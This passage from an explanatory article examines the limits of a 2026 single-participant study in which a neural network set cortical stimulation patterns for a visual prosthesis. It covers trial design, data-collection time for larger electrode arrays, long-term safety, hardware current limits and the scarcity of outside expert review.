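A proper test of adaptive against fixed settings would be feasible. If fixed settings produced a phosphene on 80 percent of trials and adaptive settings on 90 percent, researchers would need about 200 trials with each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of this study, those 400 trials would take less than two days. Researchers would also have to add sham trials, mix the two methods in random order, match their average current and keep the participant unaware of which method was in use.

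### One man, simple phosphenes, six months

The researchers trained the network on one person's cortex, so its predictions would not transfer directly to someone else. The method might still work in other people, but a single participant can't show how often. The man was also young, and his blindness came from a brain injury, which may have affected his ongoing neural activity in ways that an eye disease would not.

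There are a few other volunteers. In his abstract for The Brain and the Chip (2026), Pablo González-López, a neurosurgeon in the Spanish trial, mentions experience with five volunteers since the first operation in 2018. The team could reanalyse earlier recordings to see whether prior activity improves predictions in other people, if those experiments varied the stimulation enough. Testing the designed patterns would require a volunteer who still has an implant.

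Collecting the training data need not take long. At three seconds each, 5,818 stimulations would take just under five hours, though a real session also needs breaks and time for the participant to answer. Larger devices may need much more data. An implant with 1,024 electrodes has 523,776 pairs, about 115 times as many as an array with 96. If the amount of data had to grow in proportion, the stimulation would take more than three weeks without a pause. The amount would probably grow more slowly, because distant electrodes should interact less and a network trained on some pairs can generalize to similar ones. The study used only one array, so it provides no direct evidence on this.

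Six months is also short for a device that a person might keep for decades. DeepTech notes that the long-term safety and stability of such an implant remain unknown. A different implant, the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis, has been in people for much longer, and the October congress included a talk on its first four and a half years. That record is about the implant's durability and doesn't show whether an AI controller would stay accurate for that long.

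Using a network to set currents can be unsafe because a gradient search may select combinations that the model predicts will work but that are unlike anything in its training data, where its predictions may be badly wrong. Current and charge should therefore have fixed limits that apply regardless of the network's output. In another poster at the congress, Marta Gea Ponce proposes enforcing such limits in the hardware, where a software error cannot remove them.

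The man saw spots, patches of light and simple shapes. According to DeepTech, this is still far from recognising objects or reading. The study tested control over neural activity, and none of the announcements reports that the AI-designed patterns let the man do anything he could not do before.

### Little outside comment so far

The same group's 2025 study drew published assessments from four outside researchers. The 2026 study has attracted press coverage but little expert scrutiny, and neither DeepTech nor Zhang quotes a scientist from outside the team. Khusainov, in *Искусственный интеллект помог точнее управлять зрительным протезом у незрячего человека*, cautions that this is research with one participant and not a ready way to restore sight. In November, Parolari (2026), in *Un joven de 27 años perdió la vista y recibió un implante*, wrote that AI could help solve part of the problem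 of inconsistent images, which fairly describes the published claims.

The Elche group is continuing the work. On 28 October 2026, Antonio Lozano and Alexander Kovalev of Miguel Hernández University were due to speak at the congress about closed-loop stimulation and reading brain state in the visual cortex of blind people. With new data, the group could answer several of the questions about timing and prior activity, but independent replication would require another laboratory with its own participants.
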